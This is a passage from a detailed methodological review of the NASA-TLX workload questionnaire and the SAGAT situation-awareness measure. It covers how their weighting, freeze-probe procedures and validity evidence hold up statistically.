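- Task difficulty predicted overall workload best but said nothing about where the difficulty came from, so they split it into mental and physical demand.
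- Time pressure became temporal demand.
- They merged mental and physical effort into one scale, a decision they called arbitrary.
- Performance and frustration stayed.
- Stress went because it overlapped with nearly everything else, and type of activity because it had little to do with workload.
- Fatigue went because it rarely rose or fell with overall workload.

The evidence for leaving fatigue out of the scale is weak, because most of the experiments balanced fatigue across conditions, so it had little chance to affect the results. Researchers studying night shifts or long periods of monitoring might reasonably add a separate fatigue question.

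Hart and Staveland found that the reduced set explained almost as much of the variation in overall workload ratings as the original nine components, with a loss of no more than two percentage points for any type of task. They could not test the split between mental and physical demand, because nobody had yet rated the two separately. They also used the single overall rating as the standard for this check, although one purpose of the new index was to replace that rating with something more stable.

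### When to collect the weights

Instructions conflict on when and how often to collect weights. Under NASA's manual, experimenters collect them after participants have had at least some exposure to the task, and collect a new set for each distinctly different task. A memory search needs different weights from a tracking task, but one set can serve for many versions of the same task. When NASA's researchers collected separate weights for each version, sensitivity improved only slightly.

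*NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006), a survey of 550 studies, describes a different procedure, in which participants make their comparisons at the beginning of a study and choose the factor more closely related to their personal definition of workload. This is essentially the older procedure that Hart and Staveland had found inadequate, and Hart does not explain the discrepancy. Researchers following the 2006 paper and those following the manual will both report weighted NASA-TLX scores, but their weights will mean different things.

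The manual's procedure has better evidence. It also makes more sense for new equipment, since people who have never used a system can only guess what will be hard about it. The timing of the weighting matters less for people who know the task well. Mansikka and Virtanen's pilots gave their weights before flying, but they were combat-ready and the missions were part of their routine training.

NASA's original software could also introduce scoring errors without anyone noticing. If a participant's weights were missing, it weighted that person's ratings equally, so a lost record could leave a few raw scores among the weighted ones. If the experimenter specified that weights did not depend on the participant, it applied the first participant's weights to everyone.

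### The first validation

Hart and Staveland tested the finished index on six men, who did 13 laboratory tasks, with at least eight blocks of trials per task. The tasks included mental rotation, memory search, tracking and POPCORN, a simulation in which an operator manages several semi-automatic systems while jobs accumulate.

The men's weights varied between tasks in sensible ways. Mental demand mattered most in logical reasoning. In purely mental tasks, temporal demand mattered as much as mental demand when there was a time limit, and mental demand mattered most when there wasn't. When the men weighted the same task again, the weights were similar, except that frustration became less important as training improved their performance. The overall scores also varied with difficulty. Across the versions of POPCORN, average performance scores ranged from 200 to 700 points and average workload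 ratings from 47 to 73.

Weights tied to the task made the weighted score more sensitive to experimental changes than a single rating of overall workload, which the earlier weights had not done. Together, the six subscales accounted for 78% to 90% of the variance in the overall rating, depending on the type of task. These figures probably make the index look better than it is, because the same men gave both kinds of rating at about the same time, and someone in a bad mood might mark everything higher. Six men is also a very small sample, and Hart and Staveland presented these results as a brief first report. They did not report how the new weighted score compared with a plain average of the same six ratings, although weighting had done better than a plain average on the older nine-component scale.

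Another experiment compared ratings given aloud, on paper and by computer for easy and hard versions of three tasks. The correlations between the methods were between 0.94 and 0.96, but computer ratings were on average 7 points higher than paper ones and 2 points higher than spoken ones. A high correlation doesn't rule out such a difference, because adding 7 points to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. If a laboratory switched from paper to tablets halfway through a study, workload might appear to rise by 7 points even though the task hadn't changed. Hart and Staveland liked the spoken method least. It was the easiest to administer, but people who had to call out a number for their performance were unsure whether a high number meant good or bad.

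A repeat of the experiment four weeks later gave a correlation of 0.83 between the old and new ratings. This is good for a subjective rating, though some of the agreement presumably comes from differences in task difficulty, since a hard task should still be harder than an easy one a month later.

The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction research, notes that the developers tested validity but faults them for reporting no test of factor structure and no reliability coefficient such as Cronbach's alpha. Cronbach's alpha shows how closely a questionnaire's items rise and fall together. A low alpha would not be a serious objection to the NASA-TLX, which deliberately combines different sources of workload, since a job can be physically exhausting but mentally easy. The subscales do overlap, however. In the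 validation study, mental demand and effort had a correlation of 0.76, while physical demand and performance had one of only 0.27. Hertzum (2022), in *Associations among workload dimensions, performance, and situational characteristics*, similarly concluded from 384 papers that the subscales measure associated but somewhat independent aspects of workload.

### Raw TLX

Hart found that the most common change to the NASA-TLX was to leave out the weights, which produces a version called Raw TLX. In 29 studies that compared the two versions, Raw TLX was sometimes more sensitive than the weighted score, sometimes less and sometimes equally so. Hart therefore suggested that researchers could use either one.

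The two scores are usually similar because they are averages of the same six ratings. They also agree because people often give a high weight to whatever they rate highly. Hart and Staveland saw this with temporal demand and frustration, which participants considered important mainly when they were high. Miyake, Kuraoka and Kurosaka (2019), in *Correlations among NASA-TLX Scores*, examined a third kind of score, which omits the comparisons and weights each rating by its rank among the person's own ratings. For the task in Hart and Staveland's appendix, with weights from 6 for the highest rating to 1 for the lowest and ties splitting the difference, this gives 49.8, close to the 48.7 obtained with 15 comparisons. Across 108 ratings of a tracking task, these rank-based scores correlated at 0.96 with ordinary weighted scores, which suggests that the comparisons add little to the total.

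Mansikka and Virtanen also found that an unweighted average of pilots' ratings, leaving out physical demand, ranked 711 simulated air-combat missions almost exactly as the full weighted score did, with a rank correlation of 0.97. A high correlation is expected because both scores use the same five ratings, but the result suggests that a training unit that only wants to know which missions were hardest can skip the weights.

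Raw and weighted scores can rank tasks similarly but still differ in size. The missions averaged 43.2 raw and 47.0 weighted. Most of the gap comes from physical demand, which the pilots rated low, at 13.7 on average. It counts for a sixth of the raw score, but the pilots gave it an average weight of only 8%. In Pahr and Di Bartolomeo's study, seven people completed the full version after reading a chart, and their answers averaged 51.8 when scored raw and 65.3 when weighted. A researcher who compared a raw score from one study with a weighted score from another could easily mistake such a gap for a real difference in workload.

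Pahr and Di Bartolomeo also measured how much time and frustration the weights added. The full version took a median of 156 seconds and the raw one 81 seconds, and median frustration with the questionnaire was 70 and 40, respectively. These figures are rough because only 17 people completed the two versions, all of them volunteers recruited through visualization research groups. Participants need to give weights only once for each type of task, so the extra time would matter much less in a study with ten trials than in this one, which had a single task. Three other people saw all 15 pairs on one page and took 118 seconds on average, which is promising, but the sample is far too small to be conclusive.

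Pahr and Di Bartolomeo still favour the full version, because the weights show what people thought made the task hard. That is a good reason to collect the weights and report them separately, but a weaker reason to use them in the total, since a designer who wants to know whether time pressure is the problem can look at the temporal demand rating. Hart found that nearly 20% of studies had analysed the subscales as well as an overall score, and at least 40 studies had analysed the subscales instead of one. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* questions whether combining the ratings is legitimate, with or without weights.

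### What counts as a high score

A score of 60 means little without something to compare it with. Rebecca Grier's meta-analysis, *How High is High?*, pooled published overall scores to provide that comparison. Researchers can use the distribution to say that a score is higher than, for example, three-quarters of published scores. This helps them spot unusual results, but the pooled scores come from whatever tasks researchers chose to study, and a score near the top may still be tolerable.

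Scores are easier to interpret when compared with others from the same kind of work. In Hertzum's review of healthcare, the average score in real-life settings was 49, with nurses averaging 63 and physicians 40. A score of 65 would therefore be ordinary for a hospital's nurses but would deserve a closer look among its physicians. Even so, 63 is not necessarily an acceptable workload for nurses, since the whole profession may be overworked.

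Engineers would like a "redline", a score above which workload is too high. Hart found that few studies had proposed one for the NASA-TLX, and thought a redline that works across different tasks was a long way off because the ratings are relative. Fighter pilots in simulated combat averaged 47 even with weighting, well below the nurses' 63. The pilots probably rated each mission against other missions, and the nurses rated their work against other nursing, so the difference doesn't show that nursing is more demanding than air combat.

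Even if everyone used the lines in the same way, the scoring method could change whether a score exceeds the limit. With a redline at 60, the weighted average for Pahr and Di Bartolomeo's seven participants would have indicated overload, while their raw average would have been well below the limit. A team that needs a limit for its own system would have to choose a format and scoring method first, then find the score at which its operators begin to miss things or drop tasks.

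## Whether freezing the task distorts what SAGAT measures

Endsley chose to freeze the simulation to avoid the problems of questioning operators during or after the task. Questions during the task add to the operator's work and may draw attention to the part of the display that holds the answer. Questions afterwards come too late, because people quickly forget a misperception once events have corrected it. But a freeze interrupts the task and takes away the displays, so people must answer from memory. Critics argue that this changes how operators behave or misrepresents what they knew.

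If freezing the task lowers everyone's SAGAT scores by five percentage points, a comparison between two displays will probably still be correct. But if freezing lowers scores more with one display than with the other, the worse display may score higher.

### Interrupting the task

Endsley tested whether freezes affect performance in an experiment with six former fighter pilots, which she reported in Garland and Endsley. Each pilot flew a single simulated fighter into enemy territory against four computer-controlled aircraft, trying to shoot down as many as possible and survive. There were three conditions:

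- No stop expected: the pilot knew that the trial would measure only performance.
- Stop expected but absent: the pilot knew that SAGAT queries might interrupt the trial, but none did.
- Stop expected and made: the pilot had the same warning, and the simulation froze once, at a random point, for two minutes.

Each pilot flew five trials in each condition, in random order, for a total of 90. The condition in which pilots expected a stop but none occurred helps separate the effect of a freeze from the effect of expecting one.

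The number of kills was almost identical in the three conditions (F(2, 87) = 0.15, p = .861). Pilots died slightly more often when they expected a stop that did not happen, but the differences in losses were not significant either (F(2, 87) = 1.53, p = .223). The pilots said afterwards that knowing whether to expect a stop had not mattered to them. Endsley concluded that neither a freeze nor the threat of one has a significant effect on performance.

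This is weak evidence that freezes are harmless. A p-value of .861 means that if the conditions made no difference, 86% of such experiments would still show differences at least this large. It does not mean an 86% chance of no effect, and a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Suppose pilots lose their aircraft in half of the trials without a freeze. With 30 trials per condition, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting harm only if freezes raised that share to about 83%.

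That calculation, like Endsley's analysis, treats every trial as independent. The 87 in F(2, 87) is the number of degrees of freedom, roughly the amount of independent information available for estimating random variation. It equals 90 trials minus three conditions, which would be right if 90 different pilots had flown one trial each. A standard repeated-measures analysis of six pilots would have had 10. This mistake often leads to false positives, but here it could also have hidden a real effect. The analysis counted lasting differences in skill between the pilots as random variation, which makes a small effect shared by all six harder to detect.

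Kills and losses are also crude measures. They depend on much besides SA, so a freeze could reduce SA without changing the number of kills.

An earlier paper by Endsley, in Gilson, Garland and Koonce's *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994), describes a larger experiment in which 25 former fighter pilots flew 120 trials of two aircraft against four. Thirty trials ran without interruption. The other 90 had one, two or three freezes of half a minute, one minute or two minutes. Neither the number of freezes nor their length had a significant effect on kills or losses. Pilots sometimes resumed mid-sentence, and often could not remember whether there had been a freeze at all. Humans flew on both sides, so the freezes might have harmed both equally and left the score unchanged. The computer-controlled opponents in the six-pilot experiment make that explanation less likely. Endsley still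 viewed the results with some caution and thought more tests were probably needed.

McGowan and Banbury (2004) did find that people performed worse when a test was interrupted for SAGAT-style queries than when it was not. They used a driving hazard perception test, in which people watch traffic and respond to hazards as they develop. Anticipating a hazard is much closer to SA than winning an air battle is, so this test may have revealed harm that would not show up in kills and losses.

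*Cognitive factors mediating situation awareness*, a thesis, reports experiments with the same kind of test in which a freeze had two effects. The interruption made people worse at anticipating hazards, but the queries made them better by revealing what the task was about. The two effects seemed to cancel out.

Something similar could explain Endsley's null results, and her six-pilot experiment could not have revealed it. Every pilot flew in all three conditions, so whatever they learned from the queries would also have helped them in the trials without a freeze. The usual precaution, running half of the trials without freezes, has the same problem if the same people take part in both halves. A cleaner comparison would need a separate group who had never seen the queries.

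### Answering from memory

SAGAT participants answer queries while the displays are blank, sometimes for several minutes. If they forget quickly, they may answer a query wrong even though they knew the answer when the simulation stopped.

Endsley tested this with 12 former fighter pilots in another experiment reported in Gilson and colleagues. Two teams of six flew 15 trials in total, each ending in a freeze. The pilots then answered 26 queries in random order, so a question about altitude might come immediately for one pilot and several minutes later for another. Endsley expected errors to rise after about 30 to 60 seconds if the answers depended on short-term memory. She could check ten of the queries against the simulator's records, and for each she plotted the size of the error against the delay. None of the ten slopes differed significantly from zero. She concluded that pilots could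 report their SA for up to five or six minutes after a freeze.

Leo Gugerty (1998) found much faster forgetting. When people had to report a whole scene of moving traffic from memory, they forgot some of it during the 14 seconds the report took.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. If the pilots took five or six minutes to answer 26 queries at a steady pace, they spent 12 to 14 seconds on each. Only about one answer per freeze would then fall within Gugerty's 14 seconds, or three or four of the roughly 90 answers to any one query. Endsley's slopes would therefore have been close to flat even if the pilots lost a lot of detail in those first seconds and little afterwards. Her experiment is good evidence against steady forgetting over several minutes, but it provides little evidence about the first 15 seconds.

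The tasks also differed. A car's position relative to the others changes constantly and means little a few seconds later. Some of Endsley's queries were about things that change slowly or that a pilot has chosen, such as fuel level and the selected weapon, but others were about the altitude and airspeed of aircraft. Her pilots had an average of 3,310 hours of military flying and had practised with SAGAT in 18 trials. Endsley thinks that experts store meaningful information in long-term memory, whereas many laboratory studies used meaningless material. In a 1959 experiment by Lloyd and Margaret Peterson, people doing a distracting task could recall three unrelated letters only about 10% of the time after 18 seconds.

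The kind of recall may also matter. Answering a SAGAT query about a specific item, often with a scale or a set of options, is easier than reconstructing a scene without prompts. The pilots were also thinking about the situation throughout the freeze, because they were answering questions about it. Endsley warns that waiting or doing another task before the queries might interfere with their memory.

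Asking the queries in random order spreads any forgetting over all of them, so forgetting should lower scores without favouring one display. An analyst can check for forgetting by adding each query's position to the statistical model. If accuracy falls from the first query to the fifth, the freezes are too long for the material.

### Learning what the questions will be

Endsley draws the queries at random from everything the operator needs to know, because people shift their attention towards what they expect to be asked about. She had seen a similar trade-off between displays, when a three-dimensional display improved pilots' awareness of altitude but reduced their awareness of range and direction.

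Endsley states in Garland and Endsley that no artificial cueing can occur when the queries cover all the SA requirements, but this claim is too strong. Although random sampling stops participants from predicting the next query, they can still learn what the whole set contains. The set comes from an analysis of what operators would ideally know, which may be much more than they usually track. The queries can therefore teach participants to monitor things they would otherwise ignore.

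Whitcher (2013), in *Situation awareness of marine control room operators*, adapted SAGAT for a realistic cargo simulator and tested tanker officers who load and discharge oil, chemicals and liquefied gas. The officers managed their tasks while attending to a small number of key measurements, and their SA differed from the ideal that experts had defined. They also prepared themselves for the queries, contrary to what other researchers had claimed. Endsley's pilots reported no such preparation, perhaps because air combat left them no attention to spare or because their normal scan already covered most of the queries.

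Preparing for the questions can hide a real benefit as well as create a false one. For example, a new display might remind officers to check the pressure in a tank. If officers with the old display check it anyway because they expect a question about it, the new display will seem to add nothing. A single unannounced freeze at the end of a session would avoid the problem, but it yields only one set of answers per person, from people who have not practised.

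### Knowledge that people use but cannot state

Experienced drivers may slow down for a cyclist and be unable to recall the cyclist a few seconds later. SAGAT would record a failure of awareness, although the drivers' behaviour suggests that they registered the cyclist at some level. Since practice makes many actions automatic, the test could underrate experts in particular.

Endsley gives three replies, all in Gilson and colleagues. One is that information people process automatically still enters long-term memory, where it can affect their later responses. She cites several memory experiments in support. But a memory can affect what people do even when they can't report it, which is what the critics say happens.

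Her second reply is that the queries prompt recall by offering categories or scales. This is more persuasive, especially as SAGAT participants may guess. A driver with no conscious memory of a cyclist might still choose the correct side of the road more often than chance. The prompts will therefore recover some of the knowledge that participants can't consciously recall, though nobody can tell from the scores how much they miss.

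Endsley also argues that participants know a question may come at any time, which may help them store and retrieve the information. This answers one objection to the test, but if people remember more because they expect questions, their scores overstate what they would know in ordinary work. The argument also fits poorly with the pilots' reports that the prospect of a freeze didn't matter to them.

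Endsley accepts that SAGAT may not capture all of a person's SA, but expects it to capture the vast majority. *Cognitive factors mediating situation awareness* argues that David Milner and Melvyn Goodale's theory explains the visual side of SA in driving better than Endsley's three levels do. In that theory, one visual pathway in the brain serves conscious perception while another guides action. If that is right, SAGAT's queries capture only part of the information drivers use. Researchers can look for the rest in behaviour, for instance by recording whether drivers brake for hazards that they fail to report.

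### Information left on the display

People often don't memorize what they can look up. A pilot who can read the fuel gauge at any moment has little reason to remember the figure, so blanking the gauge makes the pilot look unaware for sensibly relying on it. Stanton, Salmon and Walker (2015), in *Let the reader decide*, defend distributed situation awareness, a theory that treats SA as a property of a whole system of people and equipment. Dan Chiappe and colleagues (2015) object to SAGAT on related grounds, arguing that blank screens cut operators off from information they are used to having in front of them.

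*How can we support the commander's involvement in the planning process* (Walker, Stanton and colleagues, 2009) compared ways for people in different places to plan together: voice alone, video, and a data link. SAGAT scores got worse as the means of communication became richer. Anyone choosing equipment by SAGAT scores alone would have given the planners only a voice link.

Stanton and his co-authors attribute the result to where information was stored. The more the equipment stored, the less the planners had to remember. With only a voice link, planners lost any information they did not remember or write down.

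The explanation is plausible, but a low score could also mean that the richer media distracted the planners and left them understanding the plan less well. To tell which happened, an experimenter would also need to know how good the plans were and how quickly the planners could find a fact when they needed it. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) addresses speed by leaving the displays visible and timing the answers.

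Endsley's answer follows from her definition of SA, in Gilson and colleagues, as the operator's internal model of the surrounding world. On this view, information on a display is not part of SA until the operator has taken it in. In San Antonio, the Honda was in clear view, but that did not help the driver, who was looking at a screen. Operators also need some awareness to know that there is something to look up.

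This is a good defence of what SAGAT sets out to measure, but it doesn't justify choosing the voice link, because planners who know less by heart may still produce a better plan. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2017), in *State-of-science*, conclude that no single approach to SA fits every problem and that researchers should match the model to the problem. Researchers studying how a team and its equipment share information need to measure more than one person's memory, but those studying whether a driver can take over from automation in five seconds do need to measure what the driver is aware of.

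### When each objection matters most

Interruption is most worrying when events unfold within seconds and the researcher wants to measure performance after the freeze. Endsley suggests that researchers who mainly want SA scores can end the trial at the freeze. This leaves no later performance to disturb, although participants may still behave differently while they wait for the questions.

Forgetting matters most with long lists of queries about exact, fast-changing details. It can bias a comparison if the queries always come in the same order, because a display that helps with the last few topics will get less credit than one that helps with the first few. Cueing distorts results most when there are few queries, when operators normally ignore much of what the queries cover, or when the design under test is supposed to direct their attention.

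Unstated knowledge is the biggest problem in practised hand-eye tasks, such as steering through traffic. It is probably a smaller problem for a control-room supervisor who must diagnose a fault and explain it to a colleague, since that requires knowledge people can put into words. Information left on the display matters most when operators have time to consult it, and when one design stores much more for them than the other.

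The imaginary San Antonio study, which compares two driver monitors, would face several of these problems. The hazard lasts only 12 seconds, and a driver who has already answered a question about a stopped car will look for one on the next drive. The researchers could therefore give each driver only one drive with a stopped car, freezing the simulation before the crash, asking a handful of queries and then ending the drive. To find out which monitor led more people to brake in time, they would also need a separate group of drivers who had never seen the queries and whose drives ran without a freeze.

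## Whether SAGAT scores predict performance, and how rival measures compare

Even if freezes did no harm and the answers fairly reflected what people knew, a design team would still want to know whether operators with good SAGAT scores also perform well, and whether another method would reveal as much with less trouble. Endsley addressed both questions in a 2021 meta-analysis of 243 studies. She invented SAGAT, so she was assessing her own method.

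Her main comparison was with SPAM, which times operators' answers while the task runs and the displays stay visible. She also looked at other real-time probes, such as questions that someone playing a part in the scenario works into the conversation. SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well. SAGAT was the most sensitive, at 94%, followed by real-time probes at 73% and SPAM at 64%. SPAM worsened performance or workload in six of the 15 studies that tested for such effects (40%), and SAGAT in none of 11. The SAGAT result is hard to reconcile with McGowan and Banbury's driving study, in which SAGAT-style interruptions made people perform worse.

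### What 94% sensitivity means

Sensitivity here is the share of studies in which a measure detected a difference in SA that theory predicted, for example between novices and experts or between two displays. It was 85.5% across 152 SAGAT studies. The 94% comes from the 64 studies that used SAGAT as Endsley intended, with freezes during the scenario, enough participants, and separate results for each query or SA level. The 85.5% figure is safer to compare with SPAM's 64%, because leaving out badly run studies would raise any method's sensitivity.

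Endsley's requirement that each query be reported separately also makes it easier for a study to succeed by luck. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) point out in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that a study needed only one significant result to count as a success. Reporting each query separately creates more opportunities to get one by chance. The air traffic study would count as a success under this rule, although the new window helped only with the conformance query.

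The count also doesn't penalize false alarms, so a measure that produced significant differences at random would score better than one that produced none. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how often SAGAT shows a difference between conditions that are really the same, and few experiments test this.

Selective publication could inflate the count much further. Suppose researchers run 100 studies of displays that really differ, and SAGAT detects the difference in 60 of them. If journals publish all 60 but only ten of the other 40, a reviewer will find 70 studies and a sensitivity of 86%. This would matter less for the ranking of SAGAT and SPAM if journals filtered both in the same way. But the ranking is also weak because researchers mostly tested the two methods in different experiments. If those using SPAM happened to study subtler design changes, SPAM would look less sensitive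 even if it were not. Experiments that use both methods on the same design change would give a much better comparison.

### Counting every correlation

Endsley scored prediction in a similar way. A paper received 1 if at least one SA measure correlated significantly and positively with at least one performance measure, 0.5 if the best result was marginal (p < 0.10), and 0 otherwise. To estimate the size of the relationship, she averaged only the significant and marginal correlations, which gave 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM.

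She left out the rest because not all SA is relevant to every kind of performance, and most studies measure only a few kinds. A pilot's knowledge of the fuel level, for example, probably has little to do with how many opponents he shoots down, so a weak correlation between the two is not evidence against SAGAT. But she used the result itself to decide what was relevant, and someone who discards every weak correlation as irrelevant can never find that SAGAT fails to predict performance.

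Bakdash and colleagues calculated how much this matters. The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. With 24 participants, a correlation must reach about 0.27 to be even marginally significant, so the average of the correlations that reach this threshold must be higher than 0.27, whatever the true correlation is. If the true correlation is 0.29, a single test has a 41% chance of being significant, but three tests have a 79% chance of producing at least one significant result, which gives the paper a perfect score.

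They then included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the 46 papers. The average fell from 0.46 to 0.29, and 92% of the individual correlations were below Endsley's average. The drop was smaller for SPAM than for SAGAT, so the finding that the two predict equally well may be partly due to the filter.

Even 0.29 could be too high, because researchers in 14 of the papers had tested another 139 correlations but either left them out or said only that they were not significant. Ten papers also treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people, as Endsley's six-pilot experiment did. One paper with ten participants reported a correlation of 0.32 as significant at p < .02, using 52 degrees of freedom instead of the correct eight. With eight, the p-value would be about 0.37.

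The reanalysis used Endsley's selection of papers, so it could not correct for flaws in that selection. Bakdash later led a new systematic review, published in 2022, of 678 correlations from 77 papers, covering ten measures of SA. The average correlation was 0.26, and the plausible range for an individual result was −0.15 to 0.60. Another meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), covers 87 studies and also reports a moderate positive relationship between SA and task performance.

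At a correlation of 0.26, SA accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of operators with above-average SA would also perform above average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. With Endsley's correlation of 0.46, the figure would be 65%. Bakdash and his co-authors conclude that, on average, SA predicts performance only weakly, and that an intervention that improves SA may not improve performance by a meaningful amount. Endsley has always called the link probabilistic, so a modest correlation doesn't contradict her theory. But if a team finds that a display raises SAGAT scores, it still has to show that the display helps people do the job.

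### Why the results scatter so widely

Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019) gathered correlations between SAGAT scores and performance from earlier experiments. Some appear below, with 95% confidence intervals from a standard formula that uses only the correlation and the number of participants.

| Task | People | Correlation | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgical task | 16 | 0.81 | 0.53 to 0.93 |
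| Military planning | 20 | 0.66 | 0.31 to 0.85 |
| Air traffic control | 18 | 0.52 | 0.07 to 0.79 |
| Avoiding crashes in a driving simulator | 190 | 0.44 | 0.32 to 0.55 |
| Handling in-flight emergencies | 41 | 0.41 | 0.12 to 0.64 |
| Missile control | 42 | Not significant | – |
| Running a control room | 36 | Not significant | – |
| Air traffic control | 13 | Not significant | – |

The apparent disagreement between the two air traffic studies could be due to sample size. In the study with 13 people, a correlation had to reach about 0.55 to be significant, so the 0.52 found in the other study would not have been significant there.

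Correlations from small samples vary widely because one or two unusual people can change the result a lot. The intervals are calculated by converting a correlation *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* people. If the true correlation is 0.29, 95% of studies with 24 people will find a correlation between −0.13 and 0.62. With 190 people, the range shrinks to between 0.15 and 0.42. Most of the table is therefore what one would expect if SAGAT had about the same modest correlation with performance everywhere and researchers tended to publish the higher results.

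However, Bakdash and colleagues estimated that about 71% of the variation between the 241 correlations reflected real differences between papers and between measures in the same paper, rather than chance.

One such difference is how precisely a study measures each person. The 0.44 in the table comes from a study by Leo Gugerty in which each participant completed at least 84 trials, so chance variation largely averaged out. Most SAGAT studies have only a few freezes per person. Measurement error lowers the expected correlation, which equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If SA and performance really correlate at 0.5, but the SAGAT score has a reliability of 0.5 and the performance score 0.7, the expected correlation is about 0.30. A reliability of 0.5 is a fair guess, as one study of nursing students found a Cronbach's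 alpha for SAGAT between 0.37 and 0.72. The correlation that Bakdash and colleagues found may therefore be weak partly because the tests were short, rather than because SA has little to do with performance.

Some high correlations arise because the SAGAT queries and the performance test overlap. McGowan and Banbury found a correlation of 0.56 between SAGAT-style answers and a hazard perception test, but some of their queries asked what would happen next, which the test also required people to anticipate. De Winter and colleagues reasonably object that this is close to correlating a measure with itself.

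### Does SAGAT add anything to a test of ability?

People with good memories and quick minds tend to do well at most things, including SAGAT and controlling aircraft. SAGAT scores could therefore correlate with performance even if awareness of the particular situation made no difference. To check, researchers look at *incremental validity*, which is how much a measure improves a prediction that already uses other information.

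Durso, Bleckley and Dattel (2006), in *Does situation awareness add to the validity of cognitive tests?*, tested 89 people on a simple simulation that the FAA used to select controllers. They first predicted three measures of performance from a large set of tests of intelligence, working memory, spatial memory, personality and more, then added SA scores to see whether the predictions improved. When people answered the SA questions with the task halted and the information gone, as in SAGAT, their scores added too little to enter the statistical model for two of the measures and improved the third prediction by only 2%. Scores on the same questions did improve the predictions when people answered them by the SPAM method.

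This is a serious problem for using SAGAT to choose trainee controllers, because a set of ordinary tests would do nearly as well. It matters much less for comparing displays, because in most such studies the same people use both displays, so their intelligence cannot explain why they know more with one than the other.

The analysis also puts SAGAT at a slight disadvantage. The ability tests were entered first, so any predictive power they shared with the SA scores was attributed to the tests. If a good memory helped controllers only by helping them keep track of the aircraft, SAGAT would add nothing to a memory test, even though it measured how well they kept track. Endsley's meta-analysis found no support for a relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, which would count against both this explanation and the idea that SAGAT is merely a memory test.

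### Asking while the displays are visible

Francis Durso's group devised SPAM and first used it with chess players. Questions about the current position separated novices from better players, but only questions about the future of the game separated intermediate players from masters.

Under SPAM, operators get credit for knowing where to find a fact they have not memorised. Nearly everyone can answer correctly with the displays in view, so the main measure is response time.

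Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, tried both methods on 12 experienced controllers who worked as instructors. In the SPAM condition, the controller's telephone rang during a simulation. Once the controller picked up, the experimenter read a question with two possible answers, such as which of two aircraft was lower, and timed the reply. Controllers took almost ten seconds to pick up and another four to answer.

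Picking up and answering have separate times for good reason. A busy controller will leave the phone ringing, so the ten seconds mostly reflect workload, while the four seconds are supposed to reflect SA. But the separation is incomplete, because a controller who picks up while still busy may also answer slowly. The answer time itself mixes several things:

- whether the controller already knew the answer or had to look for it
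- how quickly he or she could find it, which depends on the display as well as the person
- how fast the person thinks and speaks in general
- how much he or she cared about being right.

A controller who knows an altitude but double-checks it could take as long to answer as one who didn't know it and read it off the screen. That is acceptable for measuring how well a person and a display work together, but it is a drawback if the aim is to know what the person would be aware of in an emergency.

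SPAM's advantage over SAGAT in the 2006 study may come partly from this mixture, since people who find things quickly and have attention to spare will probably also do better in the simulation. Endsley makes the related criticism that SPAM scores correlate with workload. She also objects that operators can put off the question until they are less busy, so SPAM samples their easier moments. Because the task continues during questioning, asking a controller whether two aircraft will come into conflict can also prompt the controller to check and act.

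In the 1999 experiment, Durso and colleagues compared how well SAGAT and SPAM predicted two measures of performance: an expert's assessment, and the number of actions a controller still had to take when the scenario ended. With some contribution from NASA-TLX ratings, SPAM explained 53% of the variation in the expert's assessment and SAGAT 14%. For the remaining actions, SAGAT explained 74% and SPAM 13%. The two performance measures were almost unrelated, which supports Endsley's point that no aspect of SA should be expected to predict everything.

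The 74% is too high. A stepwise procedure with a lenient entry threshold of p < .15 selected three of about eight predictors using data from only 12 people, and the adjustment that Durso and colleagues applied doesn't correct for this selection. Each SAGAT score also rested on three two-choice questions about the present and three about the future.

De Winter and colleagues make the opposite mistake. They list the journal version of this study as showing only weak correlations because its regression weights ran from −0.01 to 0.24, but the size of such weights depends on the units of measurement. The weights in the SAGAT model were 0.17, 0.15 and 0.24. If they were standardised, the model could explain at most about 31% of the variation, but the reported figure is 74%. The weights therefore can't be standardised, and they don't show how strong the relationship was.

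Controllers who answered more questions about the future correctly had fewer actions left at the end, but those who answered more questions about the present correctly had more. The four who did well only on the present averaged 24 actions left, and the two who did well only on the future averaged eight. Durso and colleagues suggest that concentrating on the present can come at the expense of the future. With so few people, this is only a hint, but if it is right, a total SAGAT score could show no relationship with performance because its parts cancel out.

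The same experiment included a method without questions. The experimenters planted errors in the traffic, such as a pilot who read back an instruction wrongly, and recorded whether the controller noticed. Nadine Sarter and David Woods had argued for this approach because it stays close to the real job. Controllers working alone caught half of the errors. But each scenario had room for only four usable errors, too few to measure an individual controller well. Controllers who caught more errors alone did not catch more when working with a partner (the correlation was −0.18).

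### Watching where people look

De Winter and his colleagues propose inferring SA from eye movements instead of asking questions. An eye tracker measures continuously, doesn't interrupt the task and doesn't depend on memory. To score the eye movements, the researcher needs a record of what was worth looking at and when, much as scoring SAGAT requires a record of the correct answers.

They tested the idea on 86 students at Delft University of Technology. Each student watched seven 90-second videos of six dials, whose pointers moved at random and at different speeds, and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a marked threshold. After each video, the screen went blank and the students drew the position of each pointer on paper. They also said which dial's pointer had crossed its threshold last and which dial they would respond to next.

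The performance score was the percentage of crossings for which a student pressed the bar within half a second. The gaze score was the percentage for which the student looked at the right dial within half a second. The two correlated at 0.78 across students but only 0.31 across individual crossings, because students pressed the bar for 61% of the crossings they looked at and 28% of those they did not. The freeze-probe score, the percentage of pointers drawn on the correct side of the threshold, correlated with performance at 0.20.

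This comparison favours gaze because the gaze and performance scores cover the same crossings in the same one-second windows, and because looking at a dial is most of what the task requires. The high correlation shows that people who look at the right dial tend to respond to it, which is useful but unsurprising. It does not show that gaze can predict later performance, which de Winter and colleagues say still needs testing.

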